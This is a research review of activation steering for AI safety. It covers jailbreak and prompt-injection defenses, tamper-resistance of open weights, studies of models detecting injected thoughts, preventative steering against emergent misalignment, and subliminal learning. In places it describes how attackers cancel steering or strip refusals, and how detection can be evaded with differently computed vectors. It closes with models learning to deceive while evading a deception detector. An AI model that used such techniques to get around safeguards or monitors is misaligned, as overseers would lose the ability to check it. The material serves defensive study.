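Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested a newer method on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each training example pairs a plain request with a disguised version. The method trains the model so that its activations for the disguised request match the original model's activations for the plain one:

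Σ ‖*h*_new(disguised) − *h*_old(plain)‖²

The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, typically about six formatting tokens just before the reply. Ye and colleagues found their strongest steering directions at almost the same point. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained models to give the same output for both prompts.

On gpt-oss-20b, training on activations was a weaker defense than training on outputs against fixed attacks, but a stronger one against an attacker that adapted. With fixed prompt injections from one benchmark, the attack success rate was 29.6 percent after training on activations and 4.4 percent after training on outputs. When Shah and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended model, the rates were 37.0 percent for training on activations and 57.4 percent for training on outputs.

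A trained attacker jailbroke all five undefended models nearly every time. Training on activations cut the attacker's success rate to near zero on three of them but lowered their MMLU scores by a few points. Neither method withstood adaptive prompt injections on a small Gemma 4 model.

Steering is a better safeguard than a prompt against attackers who can only send text, though it may be less effective when nobody is attacking. Fine-tuning the model against the expected attack is at least as good as steering, and it was much better at protecting the details of an agent's actions, but it requires the developer to train the model.

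### Attackers who can reach the activations

A commercial service that let customers change activations would also let an attacker push in the opposite direction from the provider's steering. If both use the same layer and direction, the two changes simply cancel:

(*h* + *sv*) − *sv* = *h*

*Steerable by Design* (2026) studies models pretrained with a built-in way to control certain concepts. In tests on 50 concepts, an attacker who could edit activations weakened this control about as much as they weakened ordinary steering added after training.

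A prompt is no safer, because it also works by changing activations. Most fine-tuning has the same weakness. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) retested vectors that controlled refusal in four model families after several kinds of further training. The vectors still worked in every case except one, a method that steers the model during training. That method made both the original vectors and newly computed ones less effective at reducing refusals. A fine-tune designed to resist steering may therefore be the best of the three safeguards, but the evidence is limited.

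Reading activations helps an attacker much less than changing them does. Russinovich gave an attacker the exact vector and strength that the defense used, but let the attacker change only the text. The attacker could calculate how each change in wording would affect the steered model, yet succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. The same texts succeeded in 22 of 52 cases without steering.

Another test suggests why. This defense weakens as activations get longer, because the vector then changes their direction less. Text could lengthen the relevant activations by only about 1 percent, but it took no more than the equivalent of a 25 percent increase for attacks to succeed again. An attacker who could edit the activations directly would not face that limit.

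*Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (2026) argues that companies could safely let customers submit vectors as part of a prompt, because this creates no fundamentally new kind of attack if customers see only the model's output. That argument is about what an attacker could learn, but a submitted vector could also affect what the model does. Vectors don't have to match any real text, so they could put the model in states that no written prompt would produce. The proposal also covers only vectors in the input, not changes to later activations.

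*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that simple arithmetic on activations can bypass safety training, and recommends securing any interface that exposes them. A provider that offers such access still runs the model, so it can limit how much customers change the activations, filter replies and close accounts.

### Attackers who have the weights

Steering offers no protection against people who have an open model's weights, because they can edit the model's internals to suppress its refusals. They can also leave out the developer's system prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so an attacker has to do some work to undo it.

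Attackers usually need only modest work to undo a model's defenses against tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed attempts to make models resist tampering, which includes further training and changes to activations. Developers often report that their defenses withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best defenses lasted only several hundred training steps.

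In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. Every model scored at least 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with circuit breakers and one with latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues suggest that defenses like these fail partly because developers train them against only a narrow range of attacks.

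Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the most durable defenses available, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of harmful training. In one project, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

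Filtering has limits too. A model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering seems to work for broad areas of technical knowledge, such as biological threats, but not for the tendencies developers usually try to control with steering, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. An attacker may be able to run even thousands of training steps in minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars.

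*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the related goal of preventing a released model from later learning a particular ability, while keeping the model useful for other work.

Because no safeguard in the weights is reliable, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers measure what a model can do after tampering and release it in stages. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. These precautions matter because a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and then share the altered model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

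### The same direction works both ways

A direction that strengthens a safeguard can also weaken it. Shah and colleagues recovered a single direction from their defended models. Adding it to an undefended model made that model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from a defended one made it comply again. Russinovich's method normally requires this kind of symmetry, accepting a direction only if adding it makes the agent more likely to follow injected instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the attack success rate from 13.5 to 55.8 percent.

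Internal access therefore helps both defenders and attackers, and whoever makes the last change to the model has the advantage. When a company runs the model itself and exposes only text, the company makes the last change. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who runs a copy can make further changes, and the company can't take the weights back.

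## Whether models notice and resist being steered

When a developer steers a model at one layer, the later layers process the altered activation and could in principle detect the change or counteract it. A model that detects steering could behave differently while being steered, and one that counteracts it would weaken the developer's control.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

Researchers use a method called concept injection to test whether models notice steering. They add a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, and ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the test in 2025 to find out whether models can introspect, meaning observe their own internal states. Philosophers and psychologists still argue about introspection in people, and some consider it an illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research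 Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made each vector by taking the activation just before a model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

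A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement about order, a model could succeed just by reading its own text. In one failed trial, the model said it detected nothing, wrote the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The commercial Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Weak injections usually went unreported, while very strong ones took over the reply. At intermediate strengths, Opus 4.1 sometimes denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. For example, with the vector for "ocean" added, it said it detected no injected thought and then remarked that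 the ocean was calm.

To test whether injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. The results also depended on telling the model what to look for. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign of the injected concept.

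In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injection to the model, but inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as its reply. In the next turn, Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the bread vector to the activations before that reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

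### Repeating the test on open models

Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the test on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) focuses on a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The Qwen and Llama figures below are for the layer with the highest rate and exclude incoherent replies.

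| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, since steering a model toward bread makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. The wrong guesses are more informative, because a model that could tell what had been injected should make mistakes that resemble the real concept. Yet 74.8 percent of the wrong concepts that Qwen named were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but have to guess what it is, much as people in some psychology experiments invent reasons for their own behavior.

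Even the detection rates are too high, because they partly reflect a bias toward answering yes. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the layers where it detected injections better, with strong steering, it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lindsey's unrelated questions would not have revealed this bias, because they didn't resemble the injection prompt. At the better layers, Qwen still reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these absurd claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think it does detect some injections.

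In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models detect steering in particular or anything out of the ordinary. They added a third kind of trial, in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but both often described these trials as injections. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

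This shows that the models can't identify the source of a disturbance, but they might still be able to detect it. Prompts also change activations, so a model that monitored its activations accurately might still confuse prompting with steering, although here it could have read the instruction in the prompt. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that introspection does not require a model to know where a state came from.

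### What each side would accept as evidence

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires the model's report to depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input. Concept injection meets this condition, but some other tests don't. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations, and a simple classifier that saw only the input did just as well.

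The second condition is that the model must represent something about its own state, for example that its usual representation has been altered. A correct report isn't enough to show this, because a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length would detect many injections without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues would want experiments in which such a program and real self-monitoring give different results, along with evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the model.

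Lindsey similarly requires a model's report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through internal processing, not through the model's earlier text. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just a tendency to say a particular word. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement, and claims they have "some functional introspective awareness", which is unreliable and may rest on a shallow mechanism. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether such a narrow ability counts as introspection.

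*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closest to providing the internal evidence that both sides want. In Gemma 3 27B, one group of features soon after the injection responds to many different vectors and suppresses a later group that otherwise makes the model answer no. For 23.3 percent of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection whether the researchers added or subtracted the difference between the two vectors, so the effect isn't just a push along a single "yes" direction.

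The model learns to detect injections late in training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo, whose intermediate versions are public, could tell the difference only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Ablating the refusal direction greatly increased Gemma's detection rate, as the table shows, but added some false alarms. Training a single bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. A bias vector is equivalent to a steering vector, so steering a model in one way can apparently make it much better at reporting other steering. These results rule out the simplest explanations, but a detector of unusual activations could have much the same structure.

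On December 4, 2026, Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare, reviewed a year of this work in *LLM Introspection*. Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of open models and tested how much of the apparent introspection had other explanations. The results were "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other explanations account for much of the effect and generally undermine the case for introspection, but do not settle the matter. *Introspection or entropy?* also argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection, based partly on a test of whether injection also raises the score for "yes" on unrelated factual questions.

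The strongest candidates for introspection are commercial models that outsiders can't steer. Shiller therefore places the burden of proof on researchers inside the companies, who would have to show that their models differ from the open ones. Running the newer controls on Claude would be a good start, especially the questions about other models and the trials that manipulate only the prompt.

### Training a model to detect steering

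For a developer, whether detecting steering counts as introspection matters less than whether a model's behavior can depend on it. A simple internal signal that steering is present would be enough for that, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) show in *Steering Awareness* that ordinary fine-tuning can produce one. They used LoRA to train seven models to report injected vectors and name the concepts they represented, drawing on a set of 500. The training data also included random vectors, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, trials without an injection, and general instructions meant to preserve the models' other abilities.

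The table shows results for 121 new concepts. The last column gives the share of factual questions on which steering toward a particular wrong answer succeeded, before and after the training.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named after training | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | – |
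| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

None of the trained models gave false alarms in the main test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why detection is learnable by treating steering as a signal against the background of ordinary variation in activations. If *v* is the steering vector, *s* the steering strength and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes that variation, then the ratio of signal to noise is

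*s*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

In the simplest case, this ratio is the distance steering moves the activation divided by the standard deviation of activations along the direction of steering. Moving an activation 4 units gives a ratio of 2 where the standard deviation is 2, and 0.5 where it is 8. As the formula predicts, detection rises sharply with strength. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2.

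The models learned to recognize a particular family of vectors rather than steering in general. They were trained on vectors computed as differences in means, and Gemma also detected 91 percent of vectors from one kind of linear probe, which pointed in directions similar to the training vectors. It detected only 1 percent of PCA vectors of the same length. A developer or attacker could therefore avoid detection by computing the vector differently, such as with PCA.

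Training models to detect steering did not make them resist it. In all five models tested, the wrong answers became more common after training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase arises because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and the test counts only replies that contain the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained models remained fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the training creates a signal the model can report, but no mechanism that uses the signal to cancel the steering.

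The training also damaged the models. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1 percent before training. With a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Scaling the LoRA add-on down to 90 percent kept detection intact but raised Gemma's GSM8K score to only 33.2 percent.

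The rise in harmful compliance probably has little to do with detection itself, since fine-tuning on other harmless tasks can also weaken refusals. Training the same model a similar amount on an unrelated task would show how much detection adds to the rise. Whatever the cause, a developer who wanted a model to report tampering would have to repair its safety training afterward.

### Models that correct themselves partway

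Some models recover from steering without being trained to. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes steering five models with SAE features unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was turned up. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

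The researchers gave the models 38 questions and set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of the 7,892 replies contained a restart. The test counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the subject without restarting.

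A model can restart its answer because it reads off-topic text, without sensing its activations. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the off-topic opening of a steered reply, it restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time. In the same comparison, the steered model restarted 2 to 3 percent of the time. Steering also made correction harder, with the steered model succeeding in about half of its corrections and the unsteered model in about 95 percent.

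It is less clear how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal process that counters the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger reminder than an ordinary passage.

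There is some evidence that features inside the model help it recover from steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off random features did not lower it. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 14.8 percent. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

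The paper warns that this resistance could protect a model from attackers but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer. But the test used vectors chosen to be irrelevant to the prompt. Steering toward formality gives the model much less to correct, because a formal answer to a question about returning shoes still answers the question. Nobody has yet shown whether models resist steering toward honesty or harmful content in the same way.

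### Whether the usable range is narrowing

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, argues that larger models will make simple steering useless. Steering works only if it is strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. If more capable models can recover from stronger steering but still become incoherent at the same strength, the usable range will shrink until no strength works.

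The post compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which most people can ignore, and strong steering to an obsession or delusion, which impairs thinking in general. This is only an analogy, but the post also cites the evidence that models can correct themselves and detect steering. Its main concern is steering meant to stop models from recognizing tests.

The author had Claude run a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. Claude made a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. It then steered the models at various strengths while asking what type of bird a caracara is, and gave them five simple programming problems to measure damage. Smaller models answered "owl" at strengths that left their programming mostly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two other questions,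 about geography and planets, the range of strengths that produced a wrong answer without much damage also narrowed with size across the three smallest models.

Commenters objected that the method was crude. The large gap on AxBench between carefully trained vectors and differences in means supports this objection. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and one commenter advised steering more layers and asking more varied questions. Another suggested that larger models may represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so a simple push takes their activations outside the normal range.

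Models may also be unusually hard to steer toward false facts. The author suggested that larger models store well-known facts redundantly across many layers, so the other layers still supply the right answer when one is changed. That would explain the Gemma results without implying that tone, refusal or honesty is becoming harder to steer. The author thought this was the most likely reason the steering worked so poorly overall, but was still worried by the difference between small and large models.

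Another commenter attributed steering resistance to self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate when something disturbs an earlier one. This doesn't require the model to notice the steering or have a motive to oppose it. Self-repair could still narrow the usable range, so the reply is a stronger objection to the comparison with a person resisting a thought than to the prediction.

The prediction depends on how both ends of the range change with model size. Some evidence suggests that the lower end rises. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* cites a finding by Ali and colleagues that contrastive activation addition becomes less effective in larger Llama 2 models. But the upper end can rise too, as it did in Braun and colleagues' summarization tests. Activation capping also still worked on a 70-billion-parameter model. Simple steering may be getting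 harder for some targets, but the evidence does not show that it is about to fail.

One commenter reported that a different method, which steers through the structure of the weights instead of adding a vector to activations, showed no clear loss of effectiveness in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author welcomed the prospect of better methods but saw a problem with depending on them. If each larger model needs a new steering technique, a safety plan that relies on steering works only as long as researchers keep finding new ones.

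## Using steering directions during training

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its chatbot on transcripts from its best sales staff, who know the returns policy but also flatter customers. The model will learn both the policy and the flattery. The shop could steer the finished model away from flattery, but it would then have to steer every reply and accept the side effects. It could instead use the steering vector only during training and remove it afterward.

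Fine-tuning can also teach habits that are not in the data. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write code with hidden security flaws also expressed racist and sexist views in conversations unrelated to code. Steering the model before fine-tuning is not a dependable fix. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that later training can weaken steering written into the weights, even though it barely changes the edit itself.

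### From a description to a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for a trait's direction, starting from a short description of the trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues describe their own version in detail in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). A language model writes 50 questions likely to bring the trait out and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model to be steered answers each question ten times under each prompt. An automatic judge scores the answers, and the software keeps a pair of answers only if both are coherent and just one shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for answers that show the trait and those that don't, averaged over the tokens of each answer.

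A developer can watch for the trait during fine-tuning by measuring how far the model's activations extend along this vector. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers, such as advice on manipulating people. The model's average activation along the evil vector rose by 5.7, and its score for evil behavior reached about 92 out of 100.

### Steering toward the unwanted trait

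Chen and colleagues also propose preventative steering, which adds the persona vector during training and removes it afterward. For example, a developer would steer a model toward flattery while it trains to keep it from learning to flatter.

Suppose matching the tone of the sales transcripts requires a component of 6 along the flattery direction, and the model's own activations have a component of 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until the component is about 6. If the software adds 5 units during training, the model already matches the tone, and training only has to teach it the returns policy. Once the developer removes the vector, the component is 1 again. If the software adds 8 units, the total is 9, which is more flattery than the transcripts contain. Training then lowers the model's own component to −2, so the finished model flatters less than the original.

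Grant and colleagues found signs of this second effect. If ε is the steering strength, *v* the vector and *L* the training loss, then

d*L*/dε = Σ (∂*L*/∂*h*)·*v*

where the sum covers every steered token. While extra steering lowers the loss, training also pushes the activations toward the trait. Past the strength with the lowest loss, training pushes them away from it. On the evil data the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but stronger steering protected the model better. The evil score after training was 63 at a strength of 1, 33 at 2 and 3 at 9. At a strength of 2, the loss was already higher than without steering, so the vector does more than supply what the data calls for.

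Grant and colleagues also changed the training signal directly, without steering. When they forced its component along the evil vector to point away from evil, the score fell from 90 to 0.5 after one pass through the data. Removing that component instead left the score almost unchanged, at 89.6. The push away from evil therefore explains part of the protection from preventative steering, but not all of it, because removing the same component during preventative steering only weakened the protection.

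### Steering during training or afterward

In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Andy Arditi compared the two approaches on a harmless task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training data ended. This also made the model invent facts more often, perhaps because it can't distinguish new facts from made-up ones when its original training data contained neither. They then applied just enough steering to bring the rate of invented facts back to its original level.

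| | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | – |
| Training without steering | 93% | – |
| Steering after training | 37% | Fell substantially |
| Steering during training | 79% | Largely unchanged |

Steering after training pushes the model away from every uncertain statement, including the new facts. Steering during training lets the model learn those facts with the vector present, and the model isn't steered afterward. Preventative steering also had a negligible effect on MMLU scores when the training data was harmless.

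However, MMLU doesn't measure safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the researchers changed the steering strength, but refusals changed much more. With hallucination steering, the attack success rate on one test fell from 72 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61 to 22 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, so the steering may mostly have prevented that damage rather than made the models safer than they were before training. With sycophancy steering, the changes were smaller and their direction differed between safety tests.

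The steering was also less effective against hallucination than in Chen and Arditi's test. Tang and colleagues measured hallucination scores of 70 to 95 percent even at the highest strength. They steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, and their data showed the trait openly. Each of their results comes from a single run.

### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. Preventative steering supplies the unwanted concept during training, while CAFT makes it unavailable. The developer compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and uses PCA or an SAE to break the change into directions. A person or another model then reads the texts that most activate each direction and picks the ones that represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of *Q*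 are these directions, at right angles and with length 1, the software replaces each activation at the chosen layers with

*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

During training, the developer can ablate several directions at once. The ablation applies both when the model processes the text and when the training signal passes back through it, so the weights learn to do the task without those directions. After training, the developer stops ablating.

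Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine tests on five model families. Each set of training data showed one trait that the model should learn and one that it shouldn't, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than preventative steering between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. This was not an exact test of Casademunt and colleagues' original method, because Riché and colleagues derived CAFT's directions from separate examples of the unwanted trait instead of the task data. One possible weakness of CAFT is that a model can still learn the unwanted trait through directions that were not removed.

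### The verbal alternative

Inoculation prompting is meant to get the same result with an instruction. In the shop's case, the developer would add "You flatter customers" to every training transcript and leave it out when deploying the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each.

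The proposed explanation, similar to the one for preventative steering, is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts that bring out the trait more strongly before training protect better against it. Irrelevant prompts mostly don't work.

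The verbal method is simpler because it needs no access to activations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that AI companies already use it in frontier models. Riché and colleagues cite a report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in a production training run where a model had learned to cheat on its tasks.

### Vector against prompt

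*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) tests both methods on four datasets of subtly harmful code or advice. The behavior in the data represents whatever a customer wants to teach the model, so a good defense should let the model learn it while preventing misbehavior on unrelated questions. The first two columns show the published results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate test in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned math by reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training rewards the correct ones.

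| Defense | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Math accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 91% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91% |
| Selected safe examples added | 1.0% | 36.3% | – |

Steering prevented far more of the general misbehavior than the prompt did, but it also blocked more of the intended learning. It did very badly on the math test, where the model had already scored 66 percent before training, probably because the steered model wrote poor answers and then had little good work to learn from. Adding harmless examples to which a misaligned model would assign low probability gave the best overall result, without a steering vector or an inoculation prompt.

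Grant and colleagues tried to compare steering and prompting more fairly by adjusting both until each blocked about half of the writing in capitals, a harmless habit that appeared in the same data. At those settings, steering lowered the evil score from 92 to 33 and prompting lowered it to 32. Results varied between models, and on Llama-3.1-8B the score was 56 with steering and 1 with prompting.

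Steering had a clear advantage when a model already had the trait. When a moderately evil model was trained further with steering, its evil score ended up 28 points lower than after training without a defense. A single inoculation prompt lowered it by 5 points. This fits the toy example, where a large enough vector makes training push the model's own component below its starting value.

Steering can also work where no instruction brings out the trait. A model trained to refuse hate speech will refuse the inoculation prompt too, and a model can't follow an instruction to use a cipher it has never learned. In three tests of this kind, Riché and colleagues found that prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two. Their method replaces the vector with a LoRA add-on that has learned the unwanted trait. The developer attaches the add-on during training and discards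 it afterward. This method worked in all three tests and had the best average trade-off across all nine tests, but the results were too uncertain to establish how much better it is.

### Traits that come back

A model can learn to associate the unwanted trait with the inoculation prompt, when the aim was for it not to learn the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, describes models trained on data that led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, the models did this 90 percent of the time when the prompt was present and never when it was absent. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning, such as "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice", could bring back misaligned answers.

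*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back more of the trait when they produce activations closer to those of the inoculated training examples. This similarity predicts how much of the trait returns better than similarity of wording does. A prompt and its negation share most of their words and may affect activations in much the same way.

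Preventative steering leaves no sentence for a user to repeat, but it may not avoid the problem entirely. Grant and colleagues found that with both methods, most of the evil behavior that remained after training disappeared when they changed the system prompt, so at least some of the trait depended on the training context.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a steering vector during training without anyone adding one. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model given the instruction "You love cats" writes lists of numbers. Researchers remove anything that refers to cats, then use the lists to train a "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often.

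*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model picks up a teacher's preference for cats by training on numbers the teacher wrote. The instruction to favor cats shifts the teacher's activations in a way that a single vector approximates well. That vector makes the model favor cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Training the student to predict those numbers pushes its activations in the same direction, so the student comes to favor cats too.

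The teacher's vector is the average shift that the instruction caused, and the student's is the average shift that training caused. The two became increasingly aligned during training, while students trained on ordinary number lists showed little alignment. Ablating the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists removed nearly all of the transfer. Steering the teacher with the vector, without any instruction, was enough to pass on the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half, but not all, of the acquired behavior.

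The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, four had vectors that didn't work for ordinary steering, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of them. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, though these vectors carried no recognizable trait. Transfer between different models usually fails because the vector's effect on numbers is specific to each model. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) builds on this account by treating the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy evidence.

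Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning in language models only with LoRA and with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference. Under those conditions, a company that trains a model on text from a steered copy may also pass on the steering, even if it filters the text. Preventative steering has the opposite effect. If the student had the teacher's vector during training, it would already predict the unfiltered lists as well as the teacher does, so building the vector into its weights would not improve its predictions.

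### Training against an internal reading

A more direct way to use a direction is to penalize the model whenever its activations extend along it. With *u* as the flattery direction and λ as the size of the penalty, training would reduce

*L*_task + λ(*h*·*u*)

The model can lower this reading by flattering less, or by representing flattery in some other way that *u* doesn't measure. In the second case, the model would still flatter, but the developer could no longer use *u* to detect it. Such alternatives may be easy to find, since quite different vectors can produce the same behavior.

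*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that when researchers train models against a deception detector in a realistic coding task, some models stay honest and others learn to deceive in ways that evade the detector.

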